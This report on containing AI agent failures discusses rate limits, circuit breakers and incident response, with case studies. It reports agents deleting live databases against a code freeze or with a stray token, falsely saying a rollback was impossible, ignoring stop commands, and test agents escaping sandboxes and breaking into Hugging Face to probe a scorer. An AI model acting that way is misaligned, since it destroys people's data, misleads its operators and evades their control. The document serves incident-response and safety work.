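| Rate or spending limit | Messages, payments or tool calls per hour | Work below the limit | At once, if the limit is already built in |
| Read-only permissions | Payments and changes to records | Searches, summaries and answers | At the agent's next action |
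| Withdrawn credentials | Whatever the agent does through those accounts | The agent itself and its other accounts | Minutes, if responders know which accounts it has |
| Pause on new sessions | Growth in the number of running agents | Sessions already under way | As current sessions end |
| Separation of agents | Errors passing from one agent to another | Work an agent can do alone | At once for links that responders know about |
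| Staged rollout | The reach of a faulty update | The old version, for customers still waiting | From the first hour, if planned beforehand |
| Staged rollback | Harm from the faulty version, batch by batch | The faulty version, for customers still waiting | One batch at a time |

**Rate limits** can apply to each agent separately or to all agents together. If each agent may send 20 messages an hour, 40 faulty agents can send 800 and 400 can send 8,000, so the failure can still grow exponentially. Moore and colleagues similarly thought the throttle could slow a worm by up to ten times without changing its pattern of growth. A shared limit of 1,000 messages an hour prevents exponential growth once traffic reaches the limit, but healthy agents have to wait to send messages.

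The limit also has to apply to whatever is going wrong. A throttle on new contacts might suit an invoice agent, which deals with the same few suppliers every month. But it would do nothing about double payments to those suppliers, which call for a limit on how much money the agent can send.

A response team can withdraw an agent's **permissions** in stages, starting with those that allow the most harm. Narayanan and Nagaraj sort an agent's tools into four classes: reading internal data, reading outside sources, making reversible changes, and making irreversible changes. They use the classes to score risk, but a response team could also use them to decide what to withdraw first. An invoice agent that lost only the ability to make irreversible changes could still draft payments for a person to approve. Limiting an agent to read-only access doesn't stop it from leaking what it reads or giving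 wrong answers that people act on.

**Withdrawing credentials** is the first containment step in AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), a guide to the four hours after an AI agent causes harm. Responders cancel the agent's keys, tokens and open sessions at the services it uses, such as email or payments. The agent keeps running but can no longer act through those services. *First Hours* allows twenty minutes for containment, starting ten minutes after the alarm, and warns that operators routinely underestimate how much access they have granted. The guide draws on public records of real incidents, but it is a first version, and its publisher describes it as not yet "battle-tested".

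**A pause on new sessions** is gentler and slower. If sessions last half an hour on average and end at random, half of those running when the pause begins will still be running 21 minutes later. The pause also has to last until responders have diagnosed the failure. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) describes one of the 2026 incidents in which agents under test reached real systems, where responders revoked credentials but testing resumed before anyone had connected the warning signs.

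**Separating agents** reduces the number of other agents each one can affect. The experiment by Niu and colleagues suggests that cutting links could bring R below 1. It also stops any work that depends on those links.

### CrowdStrike and brakes set in advance

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a faulty configuration file that made them crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft later estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, or about 109,000 a minute, which is more than fifty times the peak rate of the Code Red worm in 2001. The failure spread because one supplier had sent the same file to everyone, and it involved neither AI nor self-copying software.

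Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did little for those that could no longer start up. Those computers could not download the fix, which was ready within 78 minutes, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version behind. Neither precaution covered this kind of file, which went out quickly because it carried information about new attacks. If the company had first sent the file to 1% of the affected machines, waited an hour and checked the results before continuing, about 85,000 machines would have crashed. Nobody could have built such a procedure during the 78 minutes. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for these files afterwards.

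The company with 4,000 invoice agents could send each update to 40 customers first, but it has to wait long enough for a fault to appear before updating the rest. If agents fail only on month-end invoices, a one-day trial in the middle of the month will miss the fault. Staging updates also delays urgent repairs, so a company needs to decide beforehand who may skip it.

A rollback in stages is harder to justify, because the faulty version keeps doing harm until the rollback is finished. Suppose the invoice company is losing $60,000 an hour across its 4,000 deployments and restores the old version in four equal batches an hour apart, starting immediately. It loses another $90,000 before the last batch is restored. That may be worth paying if the old version might misread records the new one has written, since a bad rollback to all 4,000 customers at once would cause a second incident.

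With a circuit breaker, nobody has to notice the fault in time. The invoice company could set one to pause payments whenever an agent sends the same supplier the same amount twice within an hour. The throttle's limit of 100 waiting connections is also a circuit breaker. In preliminary simulations with recorded office traffic, Twycross and Williamson found that legitimate use never triggered it.

False alarms matter more as the action becomes more drastic. Gruetzemacher argues that breakers for accidental failures are politically easy to install now because they have familiar precedents. But he generally advises against letting one shut down critical infrastructure, where a mistake could be catastrophic, except in an emergency when people can no longer carry out the shutdown themselves.

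### AIR

AIR (Agent Incident Response) is a system that makes an AI agent check for harm after its own actions and repair any it finds. Xiao, Sun and Chen presented it in *AIR* (February 2026) as the first incident-response framework for agents based on language models. Each rule is written mostly in plain English and has a trigger that names a tool, a check that describes an incident, and a remedy with instructions for dealing with it. For example, one rule makes the agent check, after it runs code, whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder and, if so, delete the copy.

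After each use of the named tool, the agent checks whether its surroundings match the description. If they do, it carries out the remedy and abandons its original task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans. Writing this rule resembles content filtering, because a rule based on one incident can defend against others like it.

Xiao and colleagues tested the framework on agents that write code, carry out household tasks in a simulated home, and use a web browser. All three ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. The agents detected more than 90% of incidents, and their attempts to remedy incidents and prevent repeats also succeeded more than 90% of the time. None of the 85 harmless tasks set off a false alarm, although the browser agent performed poorly and completed only 8 of its 35.

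| Average time in seconds | Code | Household | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the incident | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| Carrying out the remedy | 11 | 22 | 26 |
| Writing the new rule | 49 | 94 | 36 |

The whole sequence took one to two minutes, which would be fast enough for a failure that doubles every hour but far too slow for one like Slammer. The checks also lengthened harmless household and browser tasks by 40–44%.

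AIR acts only after a harmful step is complete, when the harm often can't be undone. Xiao and colleagues did not score remedies in 18 of the 25 categories of coding incident because the harm was irreversible, as when an agent posted sensitive files online. In those cases, AIR could only prevent a repeat.

Xiao and colleagues wrote their rules from the test sets' own descriptions of each risk, so they knew roughly what would go wrong. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection fell to 85% for code and 89% for the browser, and some remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file. The agent also judges whether it has caused an incident, and they acknowledge that its judgement may become less reliable in complex tasks. They tested how well a single agent cleans up after itself, not whether AIR would slow a failure spreading between many agents.

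### One failure, six blocked agents

Narayanan and Nagaraj's July 2026 simulation of a bank with 17 agents includes failures that pass between agents. A register records which agents use the output of which others. If an agent fails its tests, the system blocks everything downstream of it, even agents that pass their own tests.

In the simulation, the agent that directs share trading was made to fail. The system blocked two agents that used the failed agent's output directly and four further down the chain, while the other ten kept working. One of the blocked agents issued alerts when trades exceeded their limits. It also received data from a healthy agent, but one contaminated source was enough to block it.

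A failure in the credit agent would have blocked four others instead of six, and a failure in the agent that reports on the bank's capital would have blocked three. Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that their rule always blocks exactly the downstream agents, but this follows from how they define the rule. The simulation cannot show whether an error would have reached all six, or whether the block would have come in time.

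The experiment used artificial data instead of language models to represent each agent's reasoning, and this data was deliberately altered for the failed agent and the six blocked ones. The monitor flagged those seven and no others, but this was a much easier test than finding an unknown fault in a working bank. A real bank's register might also omit some connections, and an error could pass through those without triggering a block.

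The monitor takes an agent out of service, along with everything downstream, when the agent's reasoning changes by a large amount. For a smaller change, it sends a sample of the agent's work to a human reviewer. The agent keeps running during the review, for up to two days if it is in the riskiest group and fourteen if it is in the safest. Unless someone also restricts what the agent can do, the review just delays containment.

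### Full shutdown

A company that hosts its own model can in principle shut down every deployment within minutes. It will often have good reason to, because it can do so without estimating R or guessing when the fix will arrive. If customers can manage without their agents for a day, slowing the failure would expose them to more harm than a shutdown.

Shutting down the agents disrupts the customers who rely on them. The invoice company's customers would have to pay their suppliers by hand, and some may no longer have staff who know how. The company can reduce this disruption by preparing and practising a manual procedure, which also makes it easier to decide on a shutdown when one is necessary.

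Killing an agent can also destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. Its working memory may exist only while the program is running, and engineers may need longer to find the fault if that memory is lost. AI Investigations advises responders to use the mildest measure that ends the harm. After withdrawing the agent's credentials, they can disconnect it from the network, then freeze it with its memory intact, and kill it only if nothing else works. Freezing stops an agent as completely as killing it, but only someone who controls the machine can freeze it.

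Asking the agent to stop is much less reliable. The guide cites a case in which an agent kept deleting emails despite repeated commands to stop, until its owner killed the program on the computer itself. Even after the program is killed, scheduled tasks, new accounts or other agents that it set up elsewhere may remain, and responders have to find those separately.

A developer cannot shut down copies of a model that people have already downloaded. It can only take down the download page and warn the owners. After the Code Red worm, thousands of computer owners had not applied the available fix within six weeks. Until owners act, the services that the copies use can still cap their payments, refuse their credentials or limit their connections.

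## Which losses can be accepted, and who bears them

Under a payment ceiling, the invoice company's remaining losses are duplicate payments, which suppliers can return. Other failures destroy records, expose passwords or injure people, and some of those losses are permanent however slowly the failure spreads.

### Sorting the losses

Whether responders can accept a loss depends on whether anyone can restore what is lost, how quickly it is lost compared with how quickly people react, and whether losing it helps the failure spread.

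A deleted web page is a small loss, because its owner can restore it from a copy and the deletion doesn't help the failure spread. A stolen credential is much worse. The theft takes a moment, often nobody notices, and the credential gives access to other systems. The road junction at St. Vith was valuable for a similar reason, because whoever held it could use the roads that met there.

| Loss | Can anyone restore it? | How fast it happens | Does it help the failure spread? |
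|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted web page | Yes, from a copy | Seconds | No |
| Duplicate payments | Usually, if the suppliers cooperate | Over hours, one payment at a time | No |
| Deleted database with a separate backup | Yes, except the latest changes | Seconds | No |
| Deleted database without a backup | Only in part, from other records | Seconds | No |
| Leaked customer records | No | Seconds to minutes | Yes, if they include login details |
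| Stolen credential | Owners can replace it but not undo its use | Moments | Yes |
| Injury from a wrong instruction | Often not | Varies | No |

A loss can also become permanent during the response. AI Investigations tells responders to check which losses are becoming harder to reverse. Email services typically empty their trash folders after about 30 days, transferred money clears, and other people copy published posts. A payment ceiling that lasts a week may therefore cost more than an estimate based on the hourly figures, because some suppliers will have spent the money or gone out of business by the time anyone asks for it back. The guide ranks harm to people first, then irreversible loss of data, then money, then reputation.

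### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. He was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-English requests, and had ordered a code freeze, a period when no changes are allowed. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters when it deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

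The timing comes from the agent's own statement, reported in Fortune (2025), that it destroyed months of work "in seconds". Seconds is plausible for a database command, but "months" was at best an exaggeration, because Lemkin had been building the app for only nine days.

The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked, according to his 19 July post, quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). heise's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the app was a demo, that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work and that he is to receive compensation. SaaStr gives roughly the same number of hours for the whole project, so heise's figure may be the time he had spent on it, not the work still missing after the rollback.

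Limiting the agent to fewer commands per hour would hardly have helped, because it needed only a few to do the damage. Replit's main remedy was to give each app separate development and live databases, and to restrict the agent to the development database by default.

The false answer about the rollback matters more for sorting losses. SaaStr says it nearly prevented the recovery. Responders who believe recoverable data is permanently lost may stop looking for it, or overwrite the only copy while rebuilding. The opposite mistake, believing lost data is safe, would lead them to let a deletion continue. They need to test a backup themselves before they count anything as recoverable.

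### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes the software that car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem during a routine task in a test environment. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database and its backups. Crane, the founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

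Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. When he wrote his account more than thirty hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible, and his newest usable backup was three months old. Railway also kept off-site copies in case of disaster. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable and reports that Railway recovered the database. Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

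The loss was therefore reversible, but nobody at PocketOS knew that for three days. The data came back on Monday, too late to help the customers who had come to collect their cars on Saturday, when the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent that Saturday helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

One call did all the damage, so a limit on the number of calls could not have reduced it. A delay before the deletion took effect probably would have prevented it, and Crane raised the alarm so soon that even one hour would have been enough. Abdelwahab sums up the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Railway's website already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but the agent had used an older route that deleted them at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay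 to that route too.

Unlike a rate limit, such a delay lets the agent request as many deletions as before, but each one can be undone within two days. The method works for deletions and for payments that a bank can hold. It would be much harder to apply to leaks, because a company that held back every message its agent sends would lose much of the reason for having the agent.

The token was a separate loss. PocketOS had created it to manage web addresses, but according to Abdelwahab it gave access to everything in the account. The agent used it for one deletion. In a spreading failure, the agent could have used it to reach every other project PocketOS kept there.

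### An inbox, February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete, and to do nothing until she approved. Her inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the session, and the compressed version left out the instruction to wait.

Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and the times of her messages. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again, in capitals, at 6:03. It kept issuing commands until she ran to the computer and killed the program, at least three minutes after she noticed.

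Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports the loss of hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that the agent attempted to delete them. The commands moved messages to the trash, where Yue could probably have retrieved them for some weeks. Neither Willison nor Windows Central reports whether she did.

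An ordinary rate limit would have reduced the damage here, because the agent acted in many small steps while its owner was watching. If it trashed 300 emails in four minutes, for example, a limit of five deletions a minute would have reduced that to 20. The mail service would have to enforce the limit, since an agent that has lost one instruction could also lose an instruction to limit its deletions.

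In all three cases one agent harmed one customer's data, and the failure didn't spread. The cases show how fast an agent can destroy data and how often people can recover it, but not how losses would grow if responders slowed a spreading failure instead of stopping it.

### Other people's ground

Lemkin, Crane and Yue had each chosen to use an agent. The rental firms had only bought booking software, and the drivers had only booked a car. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into during a test, had no part in that test. In *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*, Bloch concludes that any organisation is at risk if it holds something that would help an agent reach its objective.

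When Clarke gave up 600 men east of St. Vith, he acted under public authority and answered for the decision to a chain of command that ended with an elected government. A company that lets an AI failure continue may be giving up other people's money and data, which nobody has authorized it to do.

The best argument for letting the failure continue is that a shutdown also hurts people. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 invoice agents are faulty, the company cannot tell which, and the repair takes 24 hours. The payment ceiling holds losses to $20,000 an hour, so those 200 customers lose a total of $480,000, or $2,400 each. If a day without the agent costs every customer $300 in staff time and late fees, a shutdown costs $1.2 million. Most of that falls on the 3,800 customers whose agents work correctly, and they have not consented to it either.

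Some users could lose more than money. If a hospital pharmacy relied on an agent to reorder medicines, switching the agent off without warning might leave patients untreated. The rental firms' Saturday is a real example of how badly small businesses cope when a system they depend on suddenly fails.

However, the ceiling saves money overall by making 200 customers lose eight times as much as they would in a shutdown, without asking them. The company could ask in advance, with a contract that lets each customer choose between an immediate stop and continued service under limits. The hospital would probably choose differently from a firm that can pay its bills by hand. This choice would mean more than a clause deep in the contract that permits the company to do whatever it thinks best. But suppliers, drivers and companies like Hugging Face never signed such a contract, so it cannot bind them.

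When the loss is money, compensation would answer much of the objection. If the company repaid the 200 customers in full, none of them would be worse off than in a shutdown, and the total cost would still be less than half that of a shutdown. But the company has to be able to pay, and its customers should not count on insurance.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, find that most of the risk from AI agents sits in existing policies as "silent coverage", which insurers have neither priced nor clearly accepted. Insurers are starting to write exclusions, and Trout and colleagues advise excluding, for now, losses that begin with a failure at the company supplying the underlying model. Three such companies account for over 80% of deployments, so one fault could bring claims from a large share of policyholders at once. This exclusion would leave losses from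 a failure that spreads through a shared model uninsured. The lead author works for a firm that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in a larger market for new policies, but advising insurers to exclude these losses hardly serves that interest.

A company earns money while its agents run, and the people who judge a loss tolerable are not the ones losing money, so the company may let the agents run too long. A company afraid of lawsuits may instead switch off a service that its users badly need. In both cases it helps to set the thresholds before an incident and to have someone outside the product team apply them.

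Together, these arguments support letting a failure continue when the losses can be restored and the company will repay them, or when the people affected have agreed. They give very little support for letting outsiders suffer permanent harm, unless a shutdown would harm outsiders more.

### What the law requires

The main duties to correct faults under the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring or critical infrastructure. An invoice agent would probably fall outside that category. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. In the United States, the reporting duties specific to frontier AI come from the states.

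| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | Providers of high-risk systems | Bring a non-compliant system into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it | Immediately |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Suspend use if the system may present a risk, and inform the provider and the authorities | Without undue delay |
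| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for widespread infringements or critical infrastructure |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Report serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents to the state | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
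| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Report safety incidents to the state | 72 hours |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, so a provider has to check which of those rules already apply to it.

None of the reporting duties forbids gradual containment, because they govern when a company tells the authorities, not how it limits the damage. They also cover fewer incidents than their names suggest. California's definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so none of the three deletions would have qualified. The AI Act's "serious incident" includes serious harm to health, property or the environment. A disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible, which is close to the first distinction in the sorting above.

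Article 20 comes closest to settling this. It lets the provider choose among the four remedies "as appropriate", so it seems to allow a strict limit that makes the system safe enough to comply. A limit that only made the system less harmful would be harder to defend, because the provider must act immediately and the system would still be breaking the rules. Article 26 is stricter because it requires an organisation that sees a risk to suspend use. A lender's supplier might therefore be allowed to keep a credit-scoring agent running under limits while the lender had to switch it off.

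Article 73 also affects the choice of how to slow a failure. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could distort a later finding about the cause. AI Investigations treats this as a general rule against patching or cleaning up early, which goes further than the Act. Both readings favour limits outside the agent, such as a cap at the payment service or a cancelled token, because these leave the agent unchanged.

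### The planned EU investigations

The first test of these powers may concern harm to outsiders. The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents escaped test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into other organisations' systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the proceedings could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only requested information, and on 6 December it was still assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

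Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the EU's AI Office found these insufficient and requested more information in October, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said without naming any company that the office was asking about security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

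Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted a dispute over whether the Act applies when it first reported the inquiry. The Act exempts research, and both escapes happened during tests. According to Stanciuc's report, the Commission is likely to answer that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far. If they are right, the Act would protect a company less if an escaped test model broke into its systems than if a model already on the market harmed it, even though the company had even less say in the risk from the test model.

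## What the gained time must deliver

Delay only postpones defeat unless something arrives that can end the attack. In Malaya in 1941–42, the British army gained time and received the reinforcements it was waiting for, but still lost Singapore.

### Malaya and Singapore

Britain had built a naval base at Singapore, an island off the southern tip of the Malay peninsula, but kept no large fleet there. If Japan attacked, the garrison had to hold out until warships came from Europe. Planners first estimated the wait at 42 days, but by September 1939 they had raised it to 180. When war came, Britain could spare only a small squadron. On 10 December 1941, two days after Japanese troops landed in the north of the peninsula, Japanese aircraft sank the squadron's battleship and battlecruiser.

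Lieutenant General Arthur Percival, who commanded the army in Malaya, now had to hold on for a different kind of relief, troops and fighter aircraft coming by sea. He wanted to keep the Japanese from the airfields further south, because bombers based there could have attacked the convoys. His men fell back down the peninsula for nearly eight weeks, and most of the convoys got through. An Indian brigade landed on 3 January 1942, a British brigade and about fifty crated Hurricane fighters on 13 January, and most of the rest of the British 18th Division on 29 January.

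Two days later the last defenders crossed to the island and blew a gap in the causeway behind them. The Japanese landed on the night of 8 February, and Percival surrendered on the 15th. Japanese planners had allowed 100 days for the campaign, and it took 70.

The reinforcements arrived a few units at a time, and Percival had to use some of them at once to cover the retreat. The Indian brigade was half-trained, and the Japanese destroyed it within three weeks of its landing. The 18th Division had spent most of the previous three months on ships. The retreat had also worn out the units that the reinforcements were supposed to strengthen, and more infantry could not replace the fleet that the whole plan had depended on.

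Percival had far more men than the Japanese commander, Tomoyuki Yamashita, who was short of ammunition and later called his attack a bluff. A better defence of the island might have lasted longer, but no fleet was coming and the water supply was failing. Most of the 18th Division went into captivity about two weeks after landing, so sending it made the defeat larger. Singapore's defenders had only the sea behind them, while those at St. Vith could withdraw to a new front that others had built.

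### What can relieve an AI incident

Responders to an AI failure may be waiting for a diagnosis, a rollback, a patch, new credentials or a warning to the people affected. The time each takes has varied widely.

| Relief | What it does | Documented case | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Identifies the fault and what it has reached | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | One day after its own alert, nine days after the break-in |
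| Rollback | Restores an earlier version | OpenAI's GPT-4o, April 2025 | About 24 hours, starting four days after the update began |
| Patch | Closes the weakness | The flaw that let OpenAI's agents reach the internet, July 2026 | At most ten days after the alert |
| New credentials | Make stolen ones useless | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Within three days of shutting the agents out |
| Warning | Lets others protect themselves | Hugging Face tells its users, July 2026 | Three days after shutting the agents out |

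Only the rollback ended an incident by itself. Each of the other measures dealt with part of the problem, and some had to come after others. Responders cannot replace a stolen credential until they know it was stolen. At Hugging Face, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's report of 27 July. Investigators could read the rest only after working out how the agents disguised their traffic. If the company had replaced only what the first search found, most of the stolen credentials would still have worked.

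### The GPT-4o rollback

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI described its response in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May. The rollout finished on Friday, and by Sunday, after watching how people used the model, the company had concluded that something was wrong.

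Late that night, engineers changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The changed instructions slowed the harm for roughly a day and a half, until the rollback ended it. OpenAI says the change removed much of the bad effect but gives no figure, so it may have achieved less than that suggests.

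The conditions were about as favourable as they could be. OpenAI ran every copy of the model, still had the old version, and did not need its users to install anything. The fault was not directed at any goal and could not spread by itself. Even so, some users had the flattering model for five days. Some of the company's expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but other tests looked good and OpenAI released it. The rollback could not undo advice that people had already followed.

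### The intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026

One of the escapes that the European Commission is preparing to investigate is the best-documented case of relief coming late. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal service. Some used that service to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to cheat on the test.

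The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the shared service; at about this time an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access and the messages |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; the staff on call decide that the test can continue |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the service offline, closes the weaknesses it has found and rebuilds it |
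| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again at 00:06 |
| 11 July | Agents extract data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 and run commands on them at 16:07 |
| 12 July | Many of the agents stop at about 01:30; the others carry on |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out; the last recorded action is at 14:14 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
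| 19 July | OpenAI receives a new alert at 12:03 and begins stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

The attack on Hugging Face's servers lasted about two and a half days, from Saturday morning to Monday afternoon. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) dates the detection only to "earlier this week", a week that began on that Monday. Hugging Face stopped the attack a week before anyone knew where it came from. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

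Fully understanding the incident took longer. OpenAI said on 21 July that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, and Hugging Face's later summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives the same motive. The independent review in late August concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to generate the right answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got them.

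The agents did less damage than their access allowed. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. But according to the summary that Schneier quotes, the only customer content they opened was five datasets connected with such tests.

### How many agents took part

The figures of about 1,200 agents communicating and 700 attacking come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

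Both figures are reasonable estimates. The 700 attackers were among the 1,200, who were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents in the test. Some of the 700 may have taken part only briefly. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it, although they recognised that it was outside their task.

The reviewers relied on OpenAI for their data and used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis. OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, so their counts exclude the earlier messages and the agents that attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

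### A repair that lasted two days

OpenAI's work on 5 and 6 July is the closest parallel to Malaya, because in both cases relief arrived and the defence still failed. Engineers withdrew the shared credential from new tests, blocked the weak points they had found and limited the requests agents could make. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 on 6 July. Less than 47 hours later, agents were on the internet again through a different flaw that nobody at the company had known about.

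The pause could have been used to diagnose the problem. Some staff had seen the agents' messages in May, and the responders on 27 June had traced them to an ExploitGym test. But according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand in early July that agents were cooperating, or why it mattered. They treated the problem as a compromised service, repaired the service and let the agents back in.

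The tests gave the agents a reason to keep looking for a way out. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from that group. The agents had been trained to be persistent, and some had budgets that let them work for days. Removing the apparently impossible tasks would have taken away much of their motive, but OpenAI did not know to do this until it diagnosed the problem after the attack.

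### What slowed the response

Several security tools at Hugging Face detected parts of the attack while it was happening. According to noze, nobody gave these signals a high enough priority or connected them in time. The attack also happened on a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face then had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse. It gave the logs to commercial AI models, whose safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, running on its own computers. Hugging Face says the analysis then took hours instead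 of the usual days.

The refusals probably delayed the diagnosis more than the containment. Hugging Face had shut the agents out by the afternoon of 13 July, and it doesn't say how much time it lost before changing models. It also doesn't argue that hosted models should have no filters. A model that helped anyone who claimed to be a responder would also help attackers, but providers can check defenders' identities beforehand. OpenAI (2026) announced in its first statement that it had admitted Hugging Face to a programme for verified defenders, but this came too late for the incident.

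Each company also held half of the evidence. Hugging Face had the traces of an unknown attacker, and OpenAI had agents that had been misbehaving for weeks. The connection became clear on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

OpenAI was also slow to act on its last alert, on 19 July. It first tried to stop the tests five and a half hours later. In that time, agents running on a different model read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own systems and created a new administrator account. They had regained administrator access with key material that the earlier agents had left behind.

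### Would slowing the agents have been enough?

Slower agents might have done Hugging Face much less harm. Most of the agents' actions failed, Forlini reports, so they needed many attempts, unlike the deletion at PocketOS, where a single call did all the damage. After running their first command on one server, the agents took almost 13 hours to gain control of whole clusters of servers. Hugging Face shut them out 46 hours after that first command. At a little over a quarter of their actual speed, they would not have controlled the clusters before the lockout.

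That estimate assumes the alarm would have come at the same time. Hugging Face detected the agents by connecting many small signs, and slower agents would have left fewer of them per hour. The problem is worse at OpenAI, whose alert came 276 hours after the agents regained internet access. They had extracted the first data from Hugging Face after about 77 hours. To delay that extraction until the alert, a limit would have had to cut their speed by almost three quarters. Slowing the agents might also have delayed the alert, since their activity triggered it.

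An accident provides a rough test of slowing an attack without stopping it. METR does not know why so many agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. All eleven agents that METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. According to noze's figures, recorded actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July. Halving the activity did not protect what mattered most. The remaining agents already had the access they needed, and they went on to collect database credentials, join Hugging Face's private network and download its source code.

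Separating the agents would probably have been the most valuable way to slow them. They shared methods and stolen credentials on the board, so one success could help hundreds of agents. Credentials from the first Hugging Face leak were on the board within 26 minutes. The board also weakened the limit that a budget puts on each run. For example, the agent that set up the board handed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget.

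Even so, OpenAI had no good reason to slow the failure instead of stopping it. No customer depended on the tests, so stopping them would have delayed the company's research but hurt nobody outside it. OpenAI could have stopped them on 27 June, or kept them off after 5 July until someone had explained the messages. Hugging Face could only shut the agents out, because they were running on someone else's computers.

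### Other escapes in the summer of 2026

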